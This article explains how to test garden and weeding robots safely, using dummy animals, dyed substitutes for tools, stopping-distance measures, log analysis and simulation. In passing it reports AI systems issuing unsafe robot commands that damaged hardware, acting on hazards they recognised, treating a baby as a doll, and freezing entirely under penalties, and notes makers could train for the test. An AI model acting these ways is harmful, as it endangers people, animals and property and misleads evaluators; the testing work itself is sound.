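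The testers sink potted plants into the soil of a test bed, so that they know what each one is and can rearrange them between runs. Common weeds grow among lettuces and other plants the robot should know, along with unfamiliar seedlings the owner is supposed to want and a few nursery-grown plants of rare species, such as corncockle. The maker must hand over the robot and a list of the species it was trained on before the testers choose the unfamiliar ones. Otherwise the maker could train the robot for the test, much as Steen and colleagues trained their detector on the barrel.

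The testers hide dummies of hedgehogs, toads and tortoises in the lawn, along with a nest of clay eggs. The dummies don't move, because most live hedgehogs stayed still in front of a mower. The hedgehog dummies should be warm and the toad dummies as cool as the grass, so that a robot with a heat-sensing camera gets credit only for animals it could detect in a real garden. Leaves or long grass partly cover some of the dummies.

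The testers repeat the runs in bright sun with hard shadows, at dusk and, for machines that can work at night, in the dark. *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* notes that traditional image-processing methods are sensitive to changes in light and perform much worse when an object looks like its background. A robot faces both problems when it has to detect a hedgehog in dry leaves at dusk.

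Testers replace the robot's tools with safer substitutes that show what the real ones would have hit. Dyed water replaces the herbicide, a chalked brush replaces the hoe, soft dyed discs of the same weight replace the mower blades, and a weak, eye-safe beam filmed by a camera replaces the laser. These substitutes also protect the testers and their equipment. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that researchers had to stop testing GPT-6 Astra on real robots after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged hardware.

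The testers record four things in every run.

| Measure | How to record it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of dummies and wanted plants in the robot's log before contact | A robot that misses a hedgehog's position but passes it by luck |
| Restraint under doubt | Share of unfamiliar seedlings without dye or chalk | A robot that cuts whatever it can't identify |
| Stopping distance | Gap between the dummy and the tool when the tool stops | A robot that stops only just in time |
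| Work completed | Share of weeds marked or open lawn covered | A robot that does nothing |

To pass, a robot must stay within a limit on harm and do a minimum amount of work in the same runs. Suppose it must mark at least 80 of 100 weeds and none of 60 unfamiliar seedlings. A robot that stays in its charging station marks no seedlings but fails on the weeds, as would the SafeLife programs that stopped moving under a high penalty. A robot that marks 95 weeds and four seedlings fails on harm, and one that marks 82 weeds and no seedlings passes. A farmer might prefer the robot that marks 95 weeds, so the published result should include both counts as well as whether the robot passed.

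The testers should also run the mower over each hiding place with no dummy hedgehog there. If it still turns away, it was probably avoiding the long grass rather than the dummy.

Stopping distance is a useful measure because a good machine rarely causes harm, so a count of injuries uses little of the information from each trial. Two mowers might both complete 60 trials without hitting the dummy, with one stopping 30 centimetres short of it and the other 2 centimetres short. At 38 centimetres per second, a delay of a twentieth of a second would use up almost all of those 2 centimetres, and a wet slope could easily cause such a delay. However, average stopping distance does not measure how often a robot fails to detect an animal at all.

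The 60 trials should also use 60 different hiding places. If the testers made ten passes over each of six dummies, the robot would probably fail all ten passes over a dummy its camera couldn't pick out, and six easy dummies would produce 60 successes.

### Finding out why it failed

When a robot marks a dummy or a wanted seedling, testers can use its log to find which step went wrong. In their lettuce trial, Hemming and colleagues used recorded commands to separate detection errors from mechanical ones.

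| What the log shows | Likely fault | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No object | It failed to detect the animal or plant | Sensors, lighting or training pictures |
| An object with the wrong label | It misclassified the animal or plant | Training pictures or a class for unfamiliar objects |
| An animal or a doubtful plant, and no command to stop | It detected the hazard and went ahead | The action threshold or the written rule |
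| A command to stop, followed by contact | It reacted too late | Speed, brakes or steering |

Without this step, a maker might spend a year improving a camera when the problem was the threshold. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately, and reports that many AI agents perceive hazards but fail to plan and act safely.

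When a robot keeps no useful log, testers can save its camera pictures and show them to the software again after the run, without asking it to do the job. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* did something similar, giving the model the two camera pictures from the start of each robot trial along with a safety question. If a mower drove on but its software later labels the saved picture "animal", failure to recognize the animal is an unlikely explanation. The check is less reliable if the software had more time to process the saved picture than it had on the lawn.

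### What dummies and simulation miss

A motionless dummy is a fair substitute for a hedgehog that freezes, but not for a frog that jumps. *Food's future*, a review of farm robots, warns that animals move unpredictably and may panic at a robot's noise or vibration. In an experiment with 50 live hedgehogs, Rasmussen and colleagues classed 23 as bold because they left their nest box to explore, and these reacted to the mower less predictably than the shy ones. Testers could pull some dummies across the mower's path on a string, which would also show whether the robot keeps checking a patch of lawn after its first check.

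Live animals would be more realistic, but testers can use them only if the robot can't reach them. Rasmussen and colleagues removed the mower's blades, held it on a rope, and had one person ready to press the stop button and another ready to pick up the hedgehog. With precautions like these, testers can study how an animal behaves before contact but not the contact itself, for which carcasses remain the best check. A laboratory could test the same mowers on carcasses and dummies, and trust the dummies only if the same models proved dangerous in both tests.

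Another problem is that AI-driven robots may recognise a dummy as a dummy. Chang and colleagues had to tell their models that everything in the pictures was real, because otherwise the models often called the baby a doll before acting on it. A mower that treats a plastic hedgehog as a toy may drive over it but still stop for a real one, or it may stop for every toy and miss the real animal. Varying the dummies' materials and including photographs of real animals in the replayed pictures would help to distinguish these cases.

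Dye shows which plants a blade would have touched, but not which seedlings a hoe would have buried without touching them. Testers should therefore finish by running a weeding robot over inexpensive lettuces with its tools active, then count the lettuces again two weeks later to see which recovered.

Simulation can supply thousands of trials at little cost, but only under the conditions its designers put in. In *BonnBot-I*, Ahmadi, Halstead and McCool (2023) used a simulator to compare ways of moving spray nozzles over a field. They assumed that the robot would detect every weed before it left the camera's view and that each burst would cover a spot 5 centimetres wide. These assumptions were reasonable for that comparison, but they meant that no number of simulated runs would have shown the missed weeds and off-centre bursts of the later field trial.

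The simulator that Chang and colleagues used does not model heat or breakage, so "harm" there means a dangerous arrangement of objects, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. A garden simulator would similarly show a blade touching a hedgehog but not the resulting wound.

Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) repeated five tasks on a real robot arm after finding problems in simulation. One task was to wipe an object with a wet tissue, and the object was a bare computer memory module. The study reports that the simulated failures also occurred on the real arm, including physical damage. It ran each task only once, so it could not measure how often such failures happen.

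Makers could use a simulator to run a mower past a hedgehog at thousands of combinations of angle, speed, slope and grass height, and pick out those where the blades came closest to the animal. Testers could then spend much of their limited time on a real lawn repeating those cases. They would still need trials chosen at random, because testing only the worst cases can't measure how often a mower would injure an animal in an ordinary garden.
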